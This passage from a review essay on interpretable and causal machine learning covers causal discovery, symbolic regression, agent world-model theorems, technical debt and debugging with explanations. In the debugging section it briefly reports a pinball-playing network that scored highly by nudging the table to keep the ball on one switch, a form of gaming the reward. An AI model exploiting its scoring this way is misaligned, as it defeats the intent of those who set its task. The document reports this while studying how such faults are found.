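Algorithms that learn from experiments did not do better than those that use only untreated cells, though in theory they should have. For example, GIES, a version of the algorithm GES that can also use experiments, did no better than GES. GRNBoost, which predicts each gene's activity from the others without separating causes from correlations, came first in one cell line. Sortnregress, the simple baseline from Reisach and colleagues, came first in the other. DCDI-G, which does use experiments, came second in one cell line and third in the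 other.

The algorithms are at fault, not the experiments, which Chevalley and colleagues used as the standard of truth. Most algorithms could not handle all the genes at once, so the team had to split them into groups, which made any gene outside a group a possible unrecorded confounder. Genes also regulate one another in feedback loops, which most of the algorithms rule out. According to *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, empirical methods developed for the benchmark outperformed the established causal ones.

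A biologist can learn whether reducing gene A changes gene B by comparing treated and untreated cells. The algorithms are meant for the harder task of determining whether A acts on B directly or through other genes. The test based on held-back cells cannot fully check the algorithms' results, because it does not separate direct from indirect effects.

### An equation for gravity

Scientists sometimes want an equation instead of a graph. Symbolic regression searches combinations of variables, constants and operations for a short formula that fits the data. There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so programs usually start with a few, alter and combine the best ones, and balance accuracy against length.

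Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied this to the Solar System. They trained a graph neural network on 30 years of NASA data for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) to predict each body's acceleration. One part of the network calculated a force between each pair of bodies. They then used symbolic regression to find a formula for that part alone, which is much easier than searching for a formula that explains all the orbits at once.

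The team built in a lot of physics:

- The network adds up the forces on a body and divides by a number that it learns for that body. This is Newton's second law, and the number plays the role of mass.
- The force of A on B is always equal and opposite to the force of B on A, which is Newton's third law.
- The network receives only relative positions, and the team rotated the data at random during training, so that the law would be the same everywhere and in every direction.
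- Distances and forces are on logarithmic scales, on which a power law becomes a straight line.

They did not supply the masses, the gravitational constant or the way force depends on distance. After more than 100 million candidates, the formula with the best score was Newton's:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies, and G is a constant. The network's estimates of the masses were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and estimated the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

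A force law can be used to answer causal questions, such as how the other orbits would change if Jupiter were twice as heavy. But the team supplied Newton's second law, and with it the idea that forces cause acceleration. Symbolic regression can also find accurate formulas that can't be used to answer such questions. In *Celestial Machine Learning*, Khoo, Yang and colleagues (2023) recovered Mars's elliptical orbit from Kepler's Rudolphine Tables, in some experiments by transforming the angles or narrowing the search. The ellipse describes where Mars goes, but not how its path would change if the Sun were heavier.

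### Good orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied the same subject without the built-in physics. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems explained over 99.99% of the variation in position.

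To find out whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, they designed what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a model generalises from a little new data:

1. Choose the state, meaning the quantities that determine what happens next. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make up many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state.
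3. Train a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' answers on other inputs. If the model has learned to use the state, inputs with similar states should get similar answers, and inputs with different states should usually get different ones.

Vafa and colleagues used 100 such datasets and compared the transformer with a model that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

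Vafa and colleagues also trained the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and applied symbolic regression to its predictions for five samples of solar systems. Each sample produced a different formula, and none made physical sense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the model that received the true state. They conclude that the transformer had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb. They found something similar in the board game Othello. A model trained to reconstruct the board from a list of moves often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal next moves right, which was all its original training had required.

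In reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to how the transformer represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random initial code. The network therefore had to learn which bins were neighbours, which it did only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

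Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions to keep small errors from growing out of control. They then tested how accurately linear formulas could predict various quantities from the networks' internal activity. For a network given 100 past positions, the formulas predicted the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less accurately (about 0.9). For a network given only two positions, they predicted the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9).

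The reply shows that a general-purpose network can represent the force, but the rebuttal is limited. The simulations had one planet and a fixed sun, so there were no masses to learn. A network given only two positions must compute how far the planet will depart from a straight line, and over a short step that departure is roughly proportional to the force. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that they knew to look for the force. Vafa and colleagues point out that being able to read a quantity from a network's activity does not establish that the network uses it. The network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the one that calculated forces, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the model further from Newton's law.

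### When an agent must have learned causes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model if it makes good decisions under enough different conditions. The theorem has four main premises:

- A causal graph describes the environment and includes all common causes, though the agent may not observe every variable.
- The agent's decision affects its reward but not the variables in the environment that determine the reward. Diagnosis fits this description, but steering a robot does not.
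- The best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed.
- The agent makes the best decision after any local intervention on any variable, and after any random mixture of such interventions, when it knows which change has occurred. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value.

Under these premises, in almost all such tasks, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the reward. If the decisions are slightly suboptimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causes.

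An invented example shows how decisions can reveal a causal effect. An agent earns a reward for correctly guessing whether a patient is infected. Exposure to the virus gives a person an 80% chance of infection, but an observer studying the agent does not know this figure. The observer tells the agent that an experimenter exposed the patient with probability p, and otherwise made sure the patient was not infected. The chance of infection is then 0.8 · p, which exceeds 0.5 when p passes 0.625, so the agent starts guessing "infected" at that point. The observer can then calculate the effect of exposure as 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

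An ordinary predictor does not meet the fourth premise, because its developers have tested it only on data like its training data. In the earlier model "predicted Y = X", a confounder influenced both variables. The model's error variance is 3, compared with 5 for always predicting the average. If an experimenter sets X at random with the same variance as before, the model's error variance rises to 7, and always predicting the average is better. The theorem therefore does not justify inferring causes from an ordinary predictor.

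Researchers cannot assume that a more impressive model is robust enough. They would have to test it under interventions, or already know what the interventions do. Richens and Everitt also conclude that if the training data cannot determine the causal graph, no training method can reliably produce an agent this robust. For example, data on X and Y alone usually cannot determine which one causes the other. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar argument to AI agents made of several modules, in which hidden factors may influence both the choice of action and what happens next.

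Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the approach to agents that act on their environment. They prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its actions change the environment, while an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not have learned this. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. However, if every state looks the same to the agent, its decisions may contain no information about how the environment works.

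### Models that are readable and causal

A researcher who already has a causal graph can build readable models around it. Zapata Gonzalez fits a separate additive model or symbolic formula for each variable, using only its direct causes as inputs. To predict what an intervention would do, a user fixes the value of one variable, then follows the arrows of the graph and predicts each later variable in turn.

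Zapata Gonzalez tested this on a simulated factory, where batch size influences both the number of workers and energy use, but the number of workers has no effect on energy use. The what-if question was how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units. The errors below are percentages of total energy use:

| Model | Error on ordinary test data | Error on the what-if question |
|---|---|---|
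| Additive model, all inputs | 0.22% | 10.2% |
| Additive models, causal graph | 0.15% | 0.41% |
| Symbolic formula, all inputs | 0.75% | 42.4% |
| Symbolic formulas, causal graph | 0.14% | 0.34% |

The symbolic formula that could use all inputs was short and easy to read, and it predicted energy use from productivity and the number of workers. A manager who trusted it might have cut staff to save energy, and its error of less than 1% on the test data would not have revealed the mistake.

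The results were much weaker on four harder simulated datasets. The causal graph still reduced the what-if error by at least 6 percentage points for every type of model, but the error stayed above the 100% that predicting zero every time would have given on the rescaled data. Zapata Gonzalez supplied the correct graph in every experiment and did not test graphs with missing or reversed arrows.

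## Which maintenance costs an interpretation could reduce

An engineer who wants to drop an input from a machine learning system, retrain it on newer records or switch to another data supplier needs to know what else will change as a result. Working this out can be expensive. Interpretable models are supposed to lower this cost, because engineers can see what the model uses.

### From software to machine learning

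The debt metaphor comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a report on a program for managing short-term investments. Cunningham compared releasing the first version of some code to borrowing money. Customers get the program sooner, and the programmers repay the loan by rewriting the code. Until they do, the interest is the time they spend on "not-quite-right code". Cunningham thought a little debt was useful if programmers repaid it quickly, but that too much would make a program "unmasterable" and force programmers to specialise in small parts of it.

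Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014), in *Machine Learning*, compared that technology to a high-interest credit card. The team, from Google, published a longer version in 2015. In it, Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, argue that these systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary software, plus others that arise because their behaviour depends on data. An invented food delivery company, which predicts how many minutes each order will take, can illustrate the main kinds:

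- Entanglement means that changing one part of a model can change all the others. When the company adds rainfall as an input, the weight on traffic speed changes too. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".
- A correction cascade forms when one model corrects another. The first model predicts 6 minutes too few for rural orders, so another team trains a second model that learns to add 6. When the first team fixes its model, the final predictions for rural orders become 6 minutes too long.
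- Undeclared consumers use the predictions without telling the model's owners. The payroll team might read them from a log file to calculate bonuses.
- An unstable data dependency is an input that someone else may change, such as traffic speeds from an outside supplier.
- An underused data dependency is an input that adds little accuracy but can still cause a failure if it disappears.
- A feedback loop arises when predictions influence later training data. If the company drops restaurants with long predicted times, it will never record the deliveries that could prove those predictions wrong.
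- Glue code moves data into and out of general-purpose software packages.
- Configuration debt builds up in the settings. They may have to record, for example, that one input was wrong for a few days in September and that another does not exist before October.

The last column of the table below gives remedies from Sculley and colleagues. They do not include interpretable models, but they mention a visualisation tool that shows how a change affects predictions for many groups of cases.

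| Kind of debt | What an interpretation could show | What it could not show | Ordinary tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | Which weights or curves changed after retraining | Whether the change harms anyone who uses the predictions | Compare old and new predictions, group by group |
| Correction cascades | That one model relies heavily on another's output | Whether improving the first model will make the final predictions worse | Teach the first model the special cases, or train a separate model for them |
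| Undeclared consumers | Nothing | Who uses the predictions | Access controls and service agreements |
| Unstable data dependencies | How far a change in the input would move the predictions | That the supplier is about to change it | Keep a fixed copy of the input until someone has checked the new version |
| Underused data dependencies | Which inputs the model hardly uses | How well a model retrained without them would do | Retrain without each input in turn |
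| Feedback loops | A suspicious pattern | Whether the system's own decisions produced it | Randomise some decisions, or shield some data from the model's influence |
| Glue code | Nothing | Anything about the code around the model | Give different packages a common interface |
| Configuration | Sometimes an odd curve that results from a wrong setting | Which setting is wrong | Code review, automatic checks and side-by-side comparison of settings |

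Readable models are as prone to entanglement as opaque ones. In the earlier confounder example, adding Z to a regression changed the weight on X from 1 to 0. An engineer who can read both versions will notice the change at once and may ask a useful question about it, but could not have predicted it from the old weight.

A readable model can help engineers anticipate problems from unstable inputs. Suppose the delivery model subtracts 0.8 minutes for each extra kilometre per hour of traffic speed. The supplier discovers that its sensors have been reading 5 km/h too low and corrects them. Every prediction then drops by 4 minutes, although the roads are no faster. Sculley and colleagues warn that even an improvement to an input can harm a model that has adapted to the old errors. An engineer told of the correction in advance can calculate the 4-minute drop from the weight. With an opaque model,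 the engineer could get the same answer slightly more slowly by running yesterday's orders through it twice, once with the old speeds and once with the corrected ones. Neither method helps if the supplier doesn't announce the change.

A lot of debt also lies outside the model. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system may contain at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code. *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems*, a 2021 review of earlier research, found that researchers mentioned data debt more often than any other new kind of debt. Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, used a focus group to narrow a list of 34 possible causes of debt in code to 30, and rated 24 of those highly relevant. Quick fixes during data preparation, such as careless handling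 of missing values and outliers, were prominent. An interpretation can expose a few of these mistakes, as the heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model did, but only if they visibly affect what the model learned.

### Deleting an old input

A readable model seems most helpful for finding underused inputs, because a person can look for small weights, but that check is only a start, as an example from Sculley and colleagues shows. A company replaces its old product numbers with new ones and, to ease the change, keeps both as inputs to a model. New products get only a new number, but the model still uses the old numbers for some older products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails on those products.

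A readable model could have helped the engineers more than a summary score in judging whether they could safely remove the old number before then. Suppose their model is additive and predicts whether a customer will return a purchase. On average, the old number moves the score up or down by only 0.02, which looks negligible. But if it matters for just 2% of orders, it moves the score for those orders by 1 on average, enough to multiply or divide the odds of a return by about 2.7. A list of average importances would not show this, but someone who looked at the effect for each product would see it.

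Even the full set of effects describes only the current model, but the engineers need to know how its replacement would perform. In the earlier example of two nearly interchangeable genes, retraining the best model without gene A would raise the error by only 2%, even though the weight on gene A makes it look indispensable. If the engineers kept the current model and the software filled in zeros for the missing measurements, the error would double.

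Engineers therefore have to retrain without the old number and compare the two models on held-back orders. They should check older products separately, because a loss on 2% of orders hardly affects the overall average. Sculley and colleagues recommend running such tests regularly for every input. The tests work equally well for opaque models. But they can mislead engineers who act on several results at once. The model can do without either gene alone, but removing both raises its error to about 1.25, five times the original. Engineers have to retest the remaining inputs after each deletion.

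Reading the model can reduce the computing time this testing takes by suggesting which inputs to test first. The hospital readmission model had 3,956 inputs. If one training run took an hour, testing every input would take 165 days of computing, while testing the 50 with the smallest effects would take about two. The shortlist would miss inputs like gene A, which have large weights but are easy to replace. Some readable models are also slow to retrain. Billa and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found that heavy computation was needed for GOSDT, which searches for small decision trees, and for IGANN, which uses neural networks to fit smooth curves.

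The engineers must also find out who else uses the old number. The warranty department or another team's model may need it, and nothing in the returns model can reveal this. Sculley and colleagues recommend tools that record where each input comes from and which systems use it, then check the records automatically. Such a tool would also have helped in their original example, where someone caused the failure while tidying up the code that fills a database and had no reason to read the model. Once the engineers know who else uses the old number, the safe order is to release the retrained model before deleting the code.

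### Intellectual debt

Some systems are easy to keep running even though nobody knows why they work. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, calls this gap in understanding intellectual debt. His example is aspirin, which chemists discovered in 1897 but, by his account, scientists couldn't explain until 1995. (Pharmacologists often give an earlier date, 1971, when John Vane showed that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins.) Patients benefited from aspirin before anyone could explain it, but the explanation helped researchers look for better painkillers by means other than trial and error.

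Zittrain thinks machine learning spreads the practice of using things nobody can explain from drug discovery to many other fields. Taking on this debt is often worthwhile, and it would be foolish to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody can explain it. But each unexplained drug may interact badly with the others. Ten drugs form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Zittrain expects the same problem when models use data produced by other models. No single owner is responsible for this debt, because it builds up between systems that nobody deliberately connected.

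Two booksellers on Amazon gave a small demonstration in 2011. One kept setting its price for a biology book at 99.83% of the other's, and the other kept setting its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the prices by

0.9983 · 1.27059 ≈ 1.27

At that rate, a $100 book passes $1.7 million after 41 rounds, and the cheaper copy did reach about that price. Zittrain uses the case to argue that more complicated systems will interact even less predictably. The case also shows a limit of interpretability, since each seller's rule was a single multiplication that was easy to understand, and the trouble came from how the rules interacted.

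Neil Lawrence, in *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, agrees with Zittrain about systems of many parts but is less worried about single models. Lawrence, a machine learning researcher who has worked on Amazon's supply chain, argues that a team that understands a model's context and purpose can manage it by monitoring and retraining, which he calls "progression testing". This includes writing new statistical tests after release, as people use the model in ways its designers did not foresee. On this view, letting a model go stale is technical debt, because the team has neglected maintenance. Statisticians can already examine a single model well enough, for instance by changing an input and watching the output.

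Lawrence sees a larger problem in the way engineers build big systems. They give each part to a different team, a practice called separation of concerns, so no one is concerned with the whole. In a driverless car, the part that detects cyclists may depend on the part that detects the road surface. If engineers improve the road detector, the cyclist detector may get worse, because it had adapted to the old detector's quirks. Both teams could miss this even if they understood their own models perfectly.

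Lawrence's remedy is a data-oriented architecture, in which engineers declare the data streams that pass between components instead of leaving them implicit in each component's code. Software can then trace which decisions depend on which models and test whole chains of models. This resembles the dependency records that Sculley and colleagues recommend. The architecture would show the cyclist team that the road detector feeds their model, and prompt them to retrain when the detector changes, without anyone interpreting either model.

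Monitoring can replace interpretation most easily where outcomes arrive quickly and mistakes do little harm, so the reply is convincing for a delivery company, which learns within the hour whether a prediction was right. It is weaker for the pneumonia model. If a hospital had used that model to send asthmatic patients home, monitoring would have revealed the mistake only after some of them had died. Lawrence does require the team to understand the context, but in that project a readable rule led the researchers to ask the doctors about it.

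### The upkeep of explanation tools

Post-hoc explanations can also add to the debt. The software that produces them is one more package to install, connect to the model and update. Roy, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *From Questions to Insights*, sorted 663 questions that programmers had asked about such tools, mainly SHAP and LIME, on the forum Stack Overflow:

| Problem | Share of questions |
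|---|---|
| Fitting the tool to a model or workflow | 31% |
| Plots and other visual output | 30% |
| Compatibility with other software or hardware | 20% |
| Installation | 8% |
| Speed, memory and related problems | 7% |
| Conflicting explanations | 2% |
| Converting or combining data | 2% |

One user could not run a SHAP tool on a model that combined several classifiers because the tool did not support that type. For others, installing SHAP caused conflicts with their existing data-handling software. This is the kind of glue code Sculley and colleagues describe. The median wait for installation questions with an accepted answer was 2,114 minutes, or about 35 hours.

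Roy and colleagues also surveyed 52 practitioners, and 37% chose conflicting explanations as the problem that affected them most. Only 2% of the forum questions were about such conflicts. Roy and colleagues suggest that people first struggle to make the tools run and notice the conflicts later. If so, the forum counts underestimate the trouble caused by explanations that work technically but leave a team unsure what to believe.

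*Exploring the black box* (Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) analysed 999 questions from Stack Overflow and two related forums. Troubleshooting was the largest category, at 38%, and many questions about software versions and compatibility had no accepted answer. The two studies are not independent, since both rely heavily on the same forum. Such counts also do not measure how many hours teams spend on explanation tools, or whether the tools save more time than they take.

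*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) discusses systems that use a separate model to explain the one in production. Engineers must validate both models, and the explanation can stop matching the production model unless a change to either one triggers an update of the other. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper does not measure this extra work. An additive model avoids it because it needs no separate explanation, though its software still needs updates.

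Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, claims to have measured such a decline over twelve months in a system that checks 50,000 financial transactions a day for fraud. Accuracy stayed at 98.46%, but by the day of an audit, 23% of decisions had no explanation that met the required standard. For transactions above $10,000, the figure was 62%. Pathak calls this "explainability debt" and scores each explanation by combining three things:

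quality = 0.5 · confidence + 0.3 · agreement + 0.2 · stability

Confidence is how much of the prediction the top few inputs account for. Agreement compares the rankings from SHAP and LIME, and stability measures whether similar decisions get similar explanations over time.

This case is weak evidence that explanations deteriorate while accuracy holds up, although the idea is plausible. Pathak reports that the share of poorly explained decisions grew by 0.8 percentage points a week. That rate would add about 42 points in a year, far more than the 23% found on the day of the audit. SHAP and LIME also often conflict even when nothing has gone wrong, so a low score may reflect the choice of methods as much as any change in the system.

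### Measurements of maintenance work

Few studies measure how much work maintenance takes. Hu, Rombouts and Wilms (2025), in *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms*, do so for a delivery platform that forecasts demand every 15 minutes in 32 areas of London. They compared ways of deciding when to retrain:

| Strategy | Engineer's time per month |
|---|---|
| Automatic alerts when forecast errors change | About 12 hours |
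| The same checks by hand | About 60 hours |
| Retraining every day | About 49 hours |

Daily retraining gave the most accurate forecasts, but Hu and colleagues judged it too expensive. Every strategy used the same model, a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is hard to read. Better monitoring therefore saved about 48 hours a month without making the model more readable. This supports Lawrence's claim about single models, at least where errors soon become visible.

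Other researchers study self-admitted technical debt, which consists of shortcuts that programmers acknowledge in code comments. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) compares projects built on large language models with other machine learning projects and ordinary software. The language-model projects went 492 days before the first such comment, against 204 for other machine learning projects, but their debt was hard to remove once it appeared. In all three groups, debt introduced in large code changes tended to last. *A First Look at the Lifecycle of DL-Specific Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (2025) traces most deep-learning debt to work on new features (64 cases) and bug fixes (55). These studies can count only the debt that programmers noticed and wrote down, so they are likely to miss a model's reliance on an input that nobody has thought about.

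Developers surveyed by Weber (2025) in *Explainability for Embedding AI* reported a greater need for explanatory tools when building AI systems, but their feedback suggested that existing tools fall short. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, recommends more ordinary measures, including software that tracks experiments, and suggests starting with a simple model to get the whole system working. That advice may favour readable models, but for the sake of simplicity rather than interpretation.

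None of these studies compares the work of maintaining readable and opaque models, and no other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to do so. Comparing existing projects would not be enough, because teams may choose readable models for easier problems with cleaner data. A fair test would randomly assign readable or opaque models to similar teams with the same task, data and monitoring tools, and record their hours and failures through at least a few changes to the data.

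## Whether interpretations help people find and fix faults

Researchers have tested how well interpretations help with debugging, the part of maintenance which involves noticing a fault, locating its source, repairing it and checking the repair. An interpretation may help with only some of these steps. In the pneumonia project, a readable rule helped the researchers notice the problem with asthma, and doctors suggested where it came from. The later additive model made the repair as easy as redrawing a graph, but nobody reported checking the repair.

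At each step, the interpretation has to compete with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

### A tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers that both did very well on test images. One was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the local patterns in a picture. To explain individual predictions, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output f(x) among the pixels, so that

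sum of pixel scores = f(x)

The heatmap for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but the one for the Fisher vector model highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed that, across the collection's 9,963 images, these tags appeared mainly on horse pictures.

To check the heatmap, the researchers edited some pictures. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector model's prediction of "horse" became much weaker, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model switched from "car" to "horse". Anyone can make such edits without looking inside a model, but they have to know what to edit, which the heatmap suggested. A test on horse pictures from another collection might also have revealed the fault, though not its source.

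Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, and people miss faults. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 object classes without noticing a fault in their neural network. They found it by using a computer to group similar heatmaps. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding, the strips that software adds to make a picture square, because the strips around aeroplanes were mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

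Their third example makes a weaker case for interpretation. A network that played a pinball video game scored very highly by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over the same switch. The heatmaps showed that the network ignored the flippers, but the researchers worked out the trick by watching the games.

### Hospital markers on X-rays

In DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a black-box test exposed a fault and interpretation helped locate it. The team trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the methods of recent papers. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the disease. The networks did well on held-back images from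 the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models did no better on the new images. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, as they should, but also arrows, image edges and the markers that distinguish left from right. The style of these markers differed between the sources. A generative network that turned negative images into positive-looking ones changed the lungs but often also added or removed markers.

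Swapping the markers between positive and negative images changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position in their predictions.

The study also shows how a black-box test can miss a shortcut. A network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray at any hospital. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, a network that uses sex as a clue will do well on the external test without detecting disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

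Another way to find shortcuts is to examine the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test for one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a classifier can tell positive cases from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. Classifiers for sharpness and contrast could do this in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that checks images before training and suggests which ones to review manually. These methods can prevent a fault instead of finding it later, but someone must first think of the shortcut or quality problem to test for.

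### Faults that the user does not suspect

Researchers publish successful cases more readily than failures, so controlled tests are better evidence of how often explanations work. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog images by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

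They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity on which unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The sound model did not use the tag, but its heatmaps still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a user could easily mistake it for a faulty one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

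A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. On these images, three of the four methods produced heatmaps for the faulty model that had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with those for the sound model. This is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. However, the user would normally have no sound model for comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

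Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
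| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defined in advance, such as stripes. It was the only method that led people to reject the faulty model, and only after a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning. Their table is slightly more encouraging, since heatmaps and concept scores each lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 without one. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and probably would not stop a release.

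*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic assessment of some explanations and proposes a score for comparing how well explanations of any type reveal unknown shortcuts. However, a person may overlook a difference between explanations that the score detects.

### Readable models and their readers

A readable model avoids inaccurate explanations, but people may still misread it or miss a mistake. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, who used a linear model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight inputs, but everyone got the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers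 presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what apartment prices it would predict. They didn't follow its predictions more closely than others did, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who saw the weights were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who didn't.

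The later experiments suggest that seeing the weights had put participants at a disadvantage, probably by distracting them from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers briefly warned some participants that the apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Software can produce such a warning without interpreting the model.

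The participants were members of the public who judged individual predictions, while an engineer usually looks for a pattern of mistakes. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists. According to *We Need a Human-Centered Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, slides by co-author Wortman Vaughan, they interviewed 6 data scientists about common problems, including missing values, duplicate records and redundant inputs. They watched 11 others look for such problems with interpretability tools (SHAP and additive models) and surveyed 197 more.

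Some participants trusted the tools too much. In plots of what predicts income, the age of 38 stood out, a sign of the missing values. One participant who used an additive model found this odd but decided, "I guess if that's what's shown… makes sense." In the pneumonia project, by contrast, the researchers investigated a similar oddity in their readable curves and discovered the missing heart rates. Other participants went to the opposite extreme and stopped using a tool after it confused them.

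In the survey, people who used additive models answered questions about the plots more accurately than people who used SHAP. The researchers also gave some participants false importance scores for the inputs. These participants were less confident that the explanations were reasonable, but no more suspicious of the model or the tool. Every participant had one of the two tools, so the survey can't show whether people would have found more faults using ordinary plots of the data.

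Such experiments test people alone, but companies often divide the work. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and identified three roles: people who build models, people who try to break them, and people who use them. The practitioners described interpretability as something colleagues work out together by comparing what they expect a model to do. It is plausible that a colleague might question an odd curve that a data scientist had accepted, but the researchers found participants through acquaintances and recommendations, and interviews do not measure how many faults such teams find.

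### Locating behaviour inside a language model

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network affect a particular output. The researcher replaces some internal activity in one run with activity from another and sees whether the output changes. For example:

1. Give a language model the prompt "The capital of France is" and save its internal activity at every layer and word.
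2. Give it "The capital of Italy is" and measure how strongly it prefers "Paris" to "Rome" as the next word.
3. Run the second prompt again, but at one layer and word, overwrite the activity with the saved activity from the first run.
4. Measure the preference again, and repeat for other layers and words.

Suppose the log odds of "Paris" over "Rome" are +4 for France and −4 for Italy, and that one patch changes the second figure to +2. The patch has then moved the answer

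(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 75%

of the way to the other one. The activity at that point can therefore carry most of the difference between these two prompts.

Patching is an intervention on the network, so it gives better evidence than a heatmap does of what causes an output, but it can also mislead. A patch may have no effect because another part of the network carries the same information. It may also create a combination of activity that never occurs in normal use, and the results may not hold for other prompts.

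Patching helps more with the second step of debugging than the first, because the researcher must already have one prompt that triggers the fault and a similar one that does not. The black-box alternative is to edit the prompt, as DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays. This shows which words matter but not where the network processes them. Knowing the location is useful mainly to someone who plans to change the network.

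### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

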